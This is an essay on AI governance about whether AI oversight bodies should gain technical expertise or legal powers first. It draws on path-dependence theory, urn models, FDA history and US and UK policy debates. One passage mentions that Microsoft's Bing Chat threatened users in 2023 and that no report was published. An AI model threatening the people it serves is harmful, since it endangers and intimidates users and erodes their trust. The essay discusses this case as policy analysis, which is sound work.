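# Does the order in which AI oversight bodies gain powers and expertise determine how well they work?

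## What the question means and how order could matter

An AI oversight body is an organisation that checks artificial intelligence systems, or the companies that build them, on the public's behalf. Some are regulators that can issue orders and fines, and others are institutes that test AI models and report what they find. They all need staff who understand what developers have built and some power over those developers, but governments seldom provide both at once.

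A legislature setting up an AI oversight body can hire experts first and grant powers once those experts know what to ask for. It can grant broad powers by statute first and leave the new agency to recruit afterwards. Or it can do both at once, which takes more money at the start. After ten years, each route may have produced an agency with lawyers, engineers and a right to inspect. The question is whether the agency that began with lawyers would still work differently from the one that began with engineers.

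### Basic terms

An oversight body's legal powers are what the law lets it order or impose, such as disclosure, access to a system, changes to a product, a fine or a halt to sales. For example, an agency might be able to order a developer to hand over its safety tests. Technical capacity is the staff, tools, data and money the body needs to judge the technology for itself, including engineers who can rerun those tests and find flaws in them. The order of build-out is the sequence in which the body acquires its mandate, legal powers, technical capacity, definitions and independence.

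An early definition is a legal category or threshold, set at the start, that determines which products the rules cover and how strict the rules are. For example, a law might cover only models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists even though people know of a better one and could adopt it, so an old rule that still works does not count. The threshold in the example would be locked in if it stayed in place even though regulators and companies all agreed that it covered the wrong models and they had a workable replacement.

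### Two meanings of path dependence

Choices people make under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change (Puffert, *Path Dependence*). Social scientists call this path dependence, but they use the term loosely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes a broad sense from a narrow one.

Path dependence in the broad sense, which Pierson takes from the historian William Sewell, means that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. For example, a group that has organised 40% of its potential members is in a different position if the figure used to be 100% than if it used to be 10%. This doesn't imply that a path is hard to leave, and an early step may even provoke a reaction against itself. If an agency receives powers first and embarrasses itself, and an alarmed legislature then gives it an engineering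 staff, order mattered in the broad sense because the first step led to the later correction.

The narrow sense, which Pierson adopts from the political scientist Margaret Levi, requires that each step down a path make it harder to switch to a once plausible alternative, and so make further steps in the same direction more likely. Economists call this increasing returns. Pierson borrows four sources of it from the economist Brian Arthur, and each could apply to a legal definition of a risky AI model. An agency incurs set-up costs when it writes its forms and guidance around the definition. Inspectors and company lawyers learn to apply it well. Other countries and standards bodies may copy it, so that leaving it means falling out of step with them. And companies that expect the definition to last will plan their products around it, which helps it to last.

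Pierson expects these effects to be stronger in politics than in markets. A badly designed agency has no competitor to take its customers. When a policy fails, observers struggle to tell which part failed. Politicians who make a change face its drawbacks now, while somebody else gets the benefits later. In 1981, for example, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". Legislators also deliberately make agencies hard to change, because they fear what their opponents would do with them.

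The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that only remediable mistakes deserve the worry. They argued that it makes little sense to call a result inefficient if people chose as well as they could with the information they had. If a better option was available, investors would usually have found it profitable to back it. Pierson's answer to the point about investors is persuasive, since nobody can patent a better regulator or raise venture capital for one. But he concedes that remediability is probably the right standard for policy, though not for historical explanation. By that standard, a legislature without expert advice may write a poor definition and still not be at fault, because nobody at the time could have improved it. The avoidable failure comes later, if experts arrive, see the error and cannot get it changed.

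### The urn, with numbers

The usual model of increasing returns is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is black, the urn then holds two black balls and one red, so the chance of black on the next draw is two in three. After a second black, it is three in four.

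*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the share of black balls settles down in every run, but at a different value each time. When a run starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so the expected share is 50%.

Putting two extra black balls in at the start, making three black and one red, raises the expected final share of black to 75%. The expected share stays at its starting value because a draw moves the share to 4/5 with probability 3/4 and to 3/5 with probability 1/4, which averages to 3/4. Adding the same two balls to an urn that already holds 50 of each colour moves the expected share to 52/102, or about 51%.

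| Urn at the start | Expected final share of black | Chance that black ends in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 black | 50% | 50% |
| 1 red, 3 black | 75% | 87.5% |
| 50 red, 50 black | 50% | 50% |
| 50 red, 52 black | about 51% | about 58% |

Suppose each draw represents an agency's decision about how to check a company's claim. Red means reading the company's paperwork, black means testing the system itself, and each decision makes the same choice easier next time. Two precedents for testing raise its share of later decisions by an average of 25 percentage points if they are supplied on the first day, but by only one point if they arrive after a hundred evenly split decisions. Because the draws are random, paperwork still ends up in the majority in one run in eight, even with the early precedents.

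### What the urn leaves out

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the urn's results depend on which balls were drawn, not on the order in which they were drawn. Drawing black, black, red leaves three black balls and two red, and so does drawing red, black, black. The urn therefore supports the advice to act early, but not the idea that giving a body powers before expertise leads to a different result from giving it expertise first.

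For order to matter, a draw's effect must depend on when it happens. In one of Page's variants, the number of added balls doubles each time, from one to two to four. Drawing black, black, red then leaves four black balls and five red, while drawing red, black, black leaves seven black and two red. In another, the "Founder" urn, the colour not drawn first is removed for good, so the first draw determines everything that follows. Anyone who says that order matters for regulators is relying on some rule of this kind and should be able to say which one.

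The rule can also counteract early luck. Pemantle reports a theorem on urns in which each draw adds several balls of the drawn colour and at least one of the other. The share of black balls in such an urn always returns to one half in the end, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, but the return can be very slow. When each draw adds three balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the expected gap from one half halves each time the number of draws quadruples. With 1,000 and one, the number of draws must grow by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 150 for the same reduction. A correction that slow would not help a regulator.

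The most important difference is that the urn's rule for drawing is fixed, whereas legislatures can rewrite real rules, courts can reinterpret them, and a disaster can discredit them in a week. Governments can sometimes move everybody to a new path together, as Britain's did with the metric system, although Pierson adds that switching was fairly cheap in that case and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it at the same time. In *Revised-Path Dependence*, Bednar, Page and Toole (2012) model processes in which a present outcome can change or reinterpret a past one. Such revision does not always restore balance. In one of their models, each new outcome overwrites a randomly chosen earlier one, and the process converges to a state in which all the outcomes are identical.

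### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that order influences outcomes. One agency's history cannot establish even this, since an agency that got its powers first and performed badly might have performed badly anyway. In Page's parallel from the car industry, electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, and both technologies had increasing returns. But if history were rerun, petrol would probably have won almost every time, because it was so much easier to carry to a mostly rural population. Showing that order mattered requires a comparison case in which the order differed and other things were roughly equal.

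*A Sequential Theory of Decentralization and Its Effects* (Falleti, 2004) is a good model for such a comparison, though it comes from a different field. Colombia and Argentina both transferred authority from the national government to provinces and towns. Colombia let voters choose their mayors in 1986, gave local government more money in 1991 and transferred duties such as schooling in 1993. Argentina reversed this order. Its military junta handed about 6,500 schools to the provinces in 1978 without any money to run them. A new revenue-sharing law followed in 1988 and political reform in 1994. When Falleti ranked the four largest Latin American countries by how far power had shifted towards governors and mayors, Colombia came first and Argentina last. The mechanism is also plausible. Colombia's elected mayors formed an association that lobbied for funds, while Argentina's governors, short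 of money for their new schools, had to bargain with the president for discretionary grants.

Falleti also tests rival explanations for the gap. A federal constitution does not explain it, because Argentina is the federal country of the two. The idea that Argentine governors already had all the autonomy they could get does not explain it either, because Brazil's governors started in a similar position and gained more.

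By Falleti's own account, whichever level of government was stronger at the outset tended to get its preferred reform first. In an interview in Capacity4dev's *Overviews of 30 Years of Decentralisation Processes in Latin America*, Falleti says that order matters mostly because it reflects the coalitions behind the reforms. Order might therefore reflect who held power and have little effect of its own. The comparison is also weakened because one of the four measures in the ranking, whether voters elect mayors and governors, comes close to counting the political reform as its own result. For oversight bodies, the cleanest test would be a pair in which accident set the order, for instance because a hiring freeze delayed the engineers in one country but not the other, though such pairs will be rare.

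A stronger claim, Pierson's narrow sense, is that order makes some outcomes hard to reverse. Long survival does not prove this, because a definition that has lasted twenty years may be locked in, or it may be right, or nobody may have tried to change it. The evidence to look for is how difficult the same change would be at two dates, a known alternative, and a record of who had invested in the existing rule by the time reformers tried to replace it. For Pierson, change continues within limits until something weakens the mechanism that sustains the old arrangement, so an explanation of lock-in should identify that mechanism.

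The strongest claim is that order determines outcomes. The sociologist James Mahoney, in a passage reproduced in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), reserves the term path dependence for chance events that set off chains with "deterministic properties". This is hard to prove, because one must show that existing conditions did not already dictate the first step and that the later result followed from it. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney propose searching for the nearest counterexample, the case that requires the least change for the same first step to lead to a different result, or for the same result to occur without that step. A single agency that began with powers and no experts, and became competent anyway, would disprove the claim that starting in that order always ends in incompetence. They also ask researchers to consider whether gradual change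 could explain the result instead, with many small causes pushing the same way and no single early event being decisive.

All three claims are hard to test because there are few AI oversight bodies, and most are young. Pierson warns that arguments about sequence worsen the familiar problem of many variables and few cases, because the researcher has to follow several variables through time.

### What counts as working well

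"Working well" needs breaking down, since an order of build-out that helps with one task may harm another. Five outcomes matter most:

- Accuracy of definitions: whether the legal categories cover the systems that pose the risk and leave out those that do not.
- Ability to verify claims: whether the body's own staff can test a developer's statement, or can only read the developer's report.
- Enforcement: whether a breach leads to a consequence that survives a court challenge.
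- Independence: whether the body can reach and publish a finding that a company or a minister dislikes.
- Speed of correction: how long an error stays in force after people have recognised it.

An agency can do well on one of these and badly on another. A body with strong powers and few engineers might collect many fines for late paperwork but be unable to tell whether any safety claim was true. Accuracy also has to be judged at a particular time, because a definition that fits the technology in its first year may miss most of it by the fifth. Speed of correction bears most directly on the dispute about order. Starting in the wrong order does little harm if a body can fix a bad definition within months, but if the fix takes decades, the first choice may still be in effect after everyone who made it is gone.

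## Should expertise or legal power come first?

People who want an AI oversight body to hire experts before it receives powers worry mostly about bad rules. An agency that has to regulate a technology before understanding it will probably define it badly, and that definition may remain in force after the agency understands the technology better. People who want powers first worry that experts without legal powers will learn only what companies choose to show them. By the time those experts know what to ask for, the industry may be strong enough to refuse.

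### From a deadline to a definition that companies defend

The argument for building expertise first usually starts with the deadlines that legislatures set. Suppose a law on risky AI models gives a new agency eighteen months to write the rules. The agency must define which models the rules cover while it is still recruiting engineers, so its lawyers look for an existing category. They may take one from an older statute or from the way companies sort their own products.

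In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) contends that Europe has already borrowed in this way. He writes that the European Union's AI Act copied, "almost intact", the system of rulemaking, executive review and monitoring that companies had built for themselves. He doesn't object to the copying, but he complains that nobody independent checks whether the companies follow their procedures. However, an agency without engineers could not have judged whether the procedures were worth copying, or which parts improved safety and which were just convenient for the companies.

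Some borrowed categories are stopgaps, such as legal thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) want governments to regulate early, and they defend these thresholds while accepting that computation can be a poor guide to a model's risk. One reason they give is that nothing better may be workable until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

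Even if everyone acts in good faith, once the agency publishes its category, companies design products to fall on the cheaper side of the line, and the increasing returns that Pierson describes begin.

The companies then defend what they have built. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first companies to succeed in a market are also the first to gain political influence, which they can use to lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later entrants then have a reason to copy that approach instead of trying a better one. Callander is writing about technologies, but the first companies would have a similar reason to protect a legal category that fits their products. When the agency's engineers arrive and find that the category covers the wrong models, the best-organised participants in the consultation will be those who have spent money on the existing category.

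American cigarette warnings followed part of this course. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules then overrode the states' attempts to go further. Ignorance wasn't the cause, since studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s and the US Surgeon General had formally accepted the link in 1964. The case is good evidence that lobbying can weaken a first rule, but it gives little reason to think that hiring more scientists beforehand would have produced a better one.

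Casper and colleagues argue more generally that the harm from a wrong category depends on what the category triggers. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. If a threshold decides only who must register a model with the government, a badly placed one makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to hurry with process rules.

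This is persuasive for registration. But a legislature that later decides to require permission for dangerous models will be tempted to reuse the criteria for who must register, because the agency has already written guidance on them and companies know whether they meet them. Casper and colleagues consider the worry that light duties lead to heavy ones, and reply that any tightening would come from people persuaded by the new evidence. That explains why the duties might grow, but not why anyone would revise the criteria before adding to the duties.

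### Why a weak agency may stop trying

Another argument for building capacity first is that a weak agency may fail to follow its own law. In *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, the political scientists Huber and McCarty model a legislature that passes a law, subject to presidential veto, with lower and upper limits on acceptable results. If the law takes effect, an agency with its own preferences aims for a particular result, but the actual result can miss that target. The largest possible miss, Ω, measures the agency's incapacity. It is large where officials are incompetent or corrupt, or where senior staff cannot control junior ones.

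If the result falls outside the limits, politicians catch the agency with probability γ and impose a penalty δ. They see only the result, not what the agency was aiming for, so they may punish an agency that tried to comply but missed, while one that ignored the law escapes punishment if its result happens to fall within the limits.

An example, using numbers that are not Huber and McCarty's, shows why this matters. Suppose the law allows any result from 9 to 11, and the agency would prefer 11. A capable agency misses its target by up to 1 in either direction, with every miss equally likely. If it aims at 11, its results fall between 10 and 12, so it has a 50% chance of complying. Aiming at 10 means giving up some of what it wants, but it raises that chance to 100% because every result then falls between 9 and 11.

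If an agency can miss by up to 4, aiming at 10 gives results from 6 to 14, and aiming at 11 gives results from 7 to 15. Each range spans 8, of which only 2 are legal, so the agency complies 25% of the time in both cases. Trying to comply doesn't improve its chances, so it may as well aim for the result it prefers.

Huber and McCarty assume that small errors are more likely than large ones, with the probability falling linearly to zero at Ω. Under that assumption, the weak agency still gains a little by aiming at the centre.

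| Largest error | Likelihood of errors | Compliance when aiming at the edge | Compliance when aiming at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All equally likely | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | All equally likely | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | Small errors likelier | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | Small errors likelier | 37.5% | about 44% |

In general, a law can move the agency at most γδ/(θΩ) from its own preference, as long as the expected penalty γδ is less than θΩ². A small step towards the law reduces the agency's expected penalty by at most γδ/Ω per unit of movement, because 1/Ω is the highest point of the error curve. The step also takes the agency further from the result it wants. That loss per unit is θ times the distance the agency has already moved, where θ is twice the probability that neither the president nor the legislature overrides the agency. The limit is the distance at which this loss equals the largest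 possible reduction in the penalty. If Ω, the largest possible error, doubles, the law can move the agency only half as far.

Legislators who foresee this have two reasons to hold back. First, a weak agency's results vary widely even when it obeys the law, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect. Second, the agency will ignore a strict law, so legislators have to write a looser one than they want. They call this the compliance effect, and it remains even when legislators are only amending an existing programme, where the same errors would occur with or without the new law.

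Their companion article, *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), adds that politicians in places with weak bureaucracies have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the courts. If that is right, a bureaucracy's initial weakness could discourage the reforms needed to fix it.

In the model, a heavy penalty can make up for weak capacity because δ is in the numerator of the formula, but that penalty falls on the agency, not on the companies it regulates. The model therefore doesn't support giving a weak agency the power to fine companies. Someone who favours powers first could better object that the model holds the agency's capacity fixed, so the agency cannot gain skill by using its powers. Huber and McCarty also assume that politicians and officials know equally well which policies work, and they acknowledge that most theories of delegation assume otherwise.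 An AI regulator's main handicap would be that companies know more than it does, but the model doesn't include companies. It gives good reason to expect a weak agency to drift from a detailed law, but much less reason to expect the agency to stay weak.

### What a gate makes companies produce

The case for powers first relies heavily on the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may market a new drug. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits this power with much of what people know about medicines. It cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who argues that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

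A company must show the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, so the burden of proof doesn't fall on the public. FDA staff and the company agree on end points, the measurements that will count as success. For a cancer drug, a shrinking tumour may stand in for a remission that would take years to confirm. The company then runs trials, records its reasoning and submits the documents. The agency does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's, and publishes some of the material. Companies have a further reason to cooperate because they will need approval for their next drug too.

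The AI Now Institute holds that a regulator's leverage is greatest before a product goes on sale and drops sharply afterwards. Large technology companies can treat a fine as a routine expense, but they could not do that with a refusal to let them sell a product. Requiring trials also creates work for people who know how to design them, and the institute credits the FDA with organising a whole field of expertise. On this view, legal powers come first and expertise develops as a result.

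Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, a history of American drug regulation, helps to explain how such powers can grow. Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority depends on its reputation among companies, doctors, scientists and politicians. The agency had many chances to earn that reputation because it controlled which drugs reached the market. In 1938, after an elixir of sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were safe before marketing them. The agency's most famous chance came later, when it declined to approve thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness that other countries had allowed and that caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the agency's remit from safety to efficacy.

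This history supports putting powers first less than it seems to. When Congress passed its first drug-labelling law in 1906, it gave enforcement to the Division of Chemistry, a scientific office that already existed in the Department of Agriculture. The FDA also benefited from refusing thalidomide because the refusal was correct, and it would have earned a different reputation by blocking good drugs at random. Its expertise and powers appear to have grown by turns over more than half a century, with a public disaster prompting each of the two largest steps.

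The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits particular uses of AI, such as medical or hiring tools, better than the general-purpose models they are built on. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so it is hard to say what a trial should measure. An agency negotiating the end points of such a trial would need unusually good scientists from the start.

Casper and colleagues offer an argument for early powers that doesn't depend on drug regulation. They argue that waiting for evidence before granting powers can prevent that evidence from being produced. In February 2023, Microsoft's web assistant Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that a document such as an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible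 design fault can help an opposing lawyer win in court. So a company with no duty to record dangers has a reason not to write them down.

In this form the argument doesn't depend on the agency being competent. If a law requires companies to write risk assessments and incident reports in its first year, engineers hired in the fourth year can read documents that might not otherwise exist. One objection is that companies will write vague documents if nobody at the agency can tell a good one from a bad one. Casper and colleagues propose that courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, which would make thin records risky. A judge would need technical help to do that, but could get it from experts outside the agency.

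The two camps disagree about disclosure less than they appear to. The first of the fifteen measures that Casper and colleagues propose is a national institute to study and test AI, which would provide expertise. By their count in February 2025, Britain and Canada had such an institute but none of the other fourteen measures. In the other camp, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in a 2024 article, which Casper and colleagues criticise, that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. The following year Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting to produce evidence. The main remaining dispute is over the power to stop a product.

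### How long the opportunity lasts

Legislatures may also have to grant powers first because they won't always be able to do so later. Bommasani and colleagues' main example is the internet, whose early protocols were designed for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1976 a computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place. By 2002 internet providers, businesses, governments and copyright holders all had a stake in how the network ran, and Bommasani and colleagues judge that the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

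Judged by whether the mistake could have been remedied, the internet's protocols are a fairly good example of lock-in, because researchers knew about the weaknesses and had proposed improvements. The case also counts against waiting for expertise, since the knowledge existed but the authority to act on it was missing or unused. However, it gives reason for caution about early choices, because the protocols were themselves an early choice that suited conditions at the time. The case is only indirect evidence on whether an agency should hire or legislate first, because the internet's designers were engineers building a network rather than officials building a regulator.

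Bommasani and colleagues draw another lesson from Morris, who became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. When legislators hold back, courts apply whatever law already exists. Waiting for expertise therefore leaves judges to make the rules case by case, often without much technical help.

Callander describes the same problem as a race. He assumes that people learn about a new technology mainly by using it, so a policymaker's knowledge grows only as the industry grows. But a growing industry also gains political influence, because it has more employees, more money, more public sympathy and a presence in more electoral districts. By the time the policymaker knows what to do, she may be too weak to do it. To show how fast this can happen, he cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

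Callander suggests that legislatures give a new or existing agency authority over AI early, and decide at the same time whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run it. He admits that the industry might capture the agency. He doesn't estimate how fast either side in the race he describes is moving, and people who want expertise first and people who want legal power first can both use his argument. An industry that can block new powers in five years can also block attempts to correct a bad definition, so acting early helps only if the early rule is sound or easy to change. To make rules easier to change, Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to provide ways to update thresholds, and to replace the measure they are based on if it stops tracking what matters.

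### The argument in London and Washington

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) took the expertise-first view for Britain, asking how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, building on a taskforce with £100 million of public money. He didn't want companies "marking their own homework", but the government's testing depended on companies voluntarily giving it access.

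Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed the same day. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called the claim that people don't understand AI "overly bleak" and pointed to a large body of research on how AI systems work and their social and ethical risks. Both men could be right about different risks. A government might know enough to regulate biased hiring software and still not know which test results should stop the release of a model that could help someone make a weapon.

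In 2026, US officials have argued over an "FDA for AI". Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a rule requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, responded that the president would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". In July the outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

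Critics of approval argue that the FDA's caution has caused deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the heart drug propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials take the blame if they approve a harmful drug but not if patients die waiting for a good one, so they err towards delay. The article adds that large companies can afford the wait better than start-ups, and that requiring approval for software that produces speech may be unconstitutional.

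Most of this is an argument against having a gate at all, regardless of who staffs it. But delay is relevant to whether expertise or legal power should come first, because the length of the queue depends partly on the number of qualified reviewers. According to the article, AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. If a gate had too few engineers, a six-month wait could use up about half that time.

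In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities for up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this a reasonable form but lists problems that could undermine it, including industry funding and the lack of a settled science of testing advanced models. Its contributors don't think these problems are reasons to delay. They want the body to keep standard-setting, evaluation and testing equipment separate from the outset, with no industry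 funding for the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

Proposals in Congress differ on how much power to grant at the start. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that a House bill introduced in July would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. A Senate draft goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, which would in effect stop Callander's race while the government caught up. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, joined those calling for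 FDA-style approval in October.

Gadinis thinks most of these plans neglect independence. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, he writes, the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, so any new power to block models would go to an official the president can dismiss. He also points out that California registered inspectors in September 2026 before anyone had written a standard for them to inspect against. Such inspectors have some authority and perhaps plenty of skill, but no definition of compliance.

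### Where the two views part

Much of the dispute depends on four factual questions. One is whether early definitions last, because the case for waiting is much weaker if agencies soon replace the bad ones. The FDA's process for clearing medical devices is a useful test, because it compares new devices with older ones, a method Congress wrote into law in the 1970s.

The camps also disagree about whether an agency can replace borrowed expertise with its own. A body with powers but no engineers will rely on company staff, paid auditors or industry standards. Supporters of powers first expect this reliance to be temporary. The Council on Foreign Relations piece gives reason to doubt that, because the people able to test advanced models have increasingly moved into private companies. Callander cites his work with fellow economist H. Li on how hard it is for policymakers to get companies that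 hope to profit from a technology to reveal what they know about its harms. Competition makes this even harder. An agency that never learns to check the expertise it borrows could remain dependent on it, however long it has had its powers.

Legal powers may also attract money and staff. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which does much of the enforcement against AI companies under general consumer law, had $430 million in 2023. That comparison is crude, since the FDA also oversees food, cosmetics and medical devices. The FDA's fees are better evidence that powers attract money, because companies that need approval will pay for quicker reviews. A 1992 law let the FDA charge them, but this came 54 years after the agency gained its power over new drugs, so the money can take a long time to follow. Because of the fees, the FDA must also regularly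 submit its budgets to the companies that pay them, which the AI Now Institute regards as a serious weakness.

Finally, it is unclear whether an agency can keep its expertise without powers. Huber and McCarty report that Carpenter, studying three American departments, found that agencies with a reputation for competence could start new programmes without explicit permission from Congress. They also describe a rough historical pattern. Each two-year Congress made about 240 changes to the federal code before the civil service reform of 1883, and about 340 in the following decade. The figure passed 1,300 over the period in which the reform's rules came to cover 80% of federal staff. They warn that this doesn't show that better officials caused more legislation.

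Gadinis's example is accounting. Professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. It became independent of the industry in 2001, after American regulators refused to recognise its rules unless it did, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its successor's standards. But unlike accountants writing a standard, AI testers need a company's permission, because they need access to its model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, companies grant that access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, so a company that dislikes one report can turn down the next request.

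## Whether politics and money explain more than order

A third view is that nobody really chooses the order, though people who want expertise first and people who want powers first both assume that a legislature can. An agency gets its staff and powers in whatever order its supporters can win them, and the strength of those supporters also decides how well the agency works. A strong coalition can win both a clear law and a budget for engineers, but a weak one may win only the law, because granting a power costs a legislature little, whereas it has to find money for salaries every year. An awkward order would then result from weak support and have little effect of its own.

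The order in which agencies gain staff and powers can seem to affect how well they work when it only reflects their political backing. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of 100 agencies have strong backing. Whatever the order, an agency has an 80% chance of working well if its backing is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. Most strongly backed agencies hire staff first, while most weakly backed ones receive powers first.

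| Political backing | Staff first: agencies that work well | Powers first: agencies that work well |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Weak | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All agencies | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Agencies with equal backing have the same chances of success whether or not they hire staff first. The bottom row shows a 30-percentage-point advantage for hiring staff first only because it combines agencies with different levels of backing. The strength of a real agency's backing isn't directly visible, so a similar gap could be mistaken for an effect of hiring order.

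### Agencies designed partly by their opponents

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 chapter that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective", according to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on his work. He blamed the bargaining that creates an agency. The interest group that wins a new agency knows that its opponents may hold power later, so it tries to protect the agency from them by asking for a detailed statute, professional staff, few political appointees and court-like procedures for making decisions. Some of these protections also make the agency rigid, so the group would not ask for them if it cared only about performance.

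The losing side usually has enough votes to demand concessions, and it wants the agency to work badly. It asks for hearings, rights of appeal, opportunities for delay and a requirement that the agency justify its decisions with "objective" assessments. Presidents then add their own controls, because the public holds them responsible for how well the government works.

One of Moe's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates dangers at work. Unions didn't trust future governments to enforce the law, so they won awkward mechanisms to force the agency to act, while business groups won a fragmented administrative structure.

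If Moe is right, a country can't fix a weak agency just by copying the order in which a successful one gained powers and expertise. Opponents who lose the argument over order can bargain for other limits, such as letting the agency hire experts but not publish their findings. They may also support hiring experts first, because that delays giving the agency its powers.

But Moe also wrote that the structure first chosen for an agency is normally "far more enduring, and consequential" than later choices. That fits badly with the idea that order is only a symptom, because even if politics explains why an agency started with a bad structure, the structure may still do damage after the politics has changed.

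Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast offered a related theory in 1987, which Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* summarises. They proposed that politicians write much of administrative law to keep control of agencies without watching them closely. When an agency must publish its plans and collect comments, the groups its decisions would affect get early warning. Those groups can complain or sue, so they and the courts do part of the supervising. The procedures also make it harder for the agency to adopt policies that these groups oppose. Both effects help the coalition that passed the law protect its bargain.

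Legislators seem to take procedure seriously. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1970 Congress let the EPA write air pollution rules with few procedural requirements. In 1977, after long debate, Congress required the agency to keep a fuller written record and explain its reasons for each rule more clearly.

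Politics can also determine when agencies get procedures. American politicians and interest groups argued for a decade over what procedures to require of the New Deal's regulatory agencies, and Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act only in 1946. The agencies therefore had powers long before they had a common set of procedures. In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, the same three scholars, writing as McNollgast, set out to explain the delay with a political theory. If the theory is right, the political struggle produced this order.

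One objection to the 1987 theory is that the coalition that writes the procedures eventually leaves office and its successors gain control of them. In *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, Shapiro says he found support for this objection in state regulation of child care centres. But he reconsidered after watching the first Trump administration lose repeatedly in court for failing to follow procedures. For example, the Supreme Court stopped the Census Bureau from adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the bureau had not given a reasoned explanation. Shapiro concludes that officials can bend most procedures, but only within limits. Those limits constrained an administration that wanted something different, so the early choice of procedures had some effect of its own.

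### Four ways an early rule can change

A different problem for the view that early choices become locked in is that rules can change a great deal without anyone repealing them. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) distinguishes four kinds of change.

Displacement means replacing old rules with new ones, either suddenly or over many years. In 1970, for example, Congress took responsibility for American air pollution control from the Public Health Service and gave it to the new EPA.

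Layering means adding new rules to old ones that stay in force. The Administrative Procedure Act, for example, set common procedures for agencies that already had their own statutes. Each addition may be small, but together they can change how the original rules work.

Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but the world around it changes. If a legislature sets a minimum wage in dollars and leaves it unchanged while prices rise, the rule protects workers less each year.

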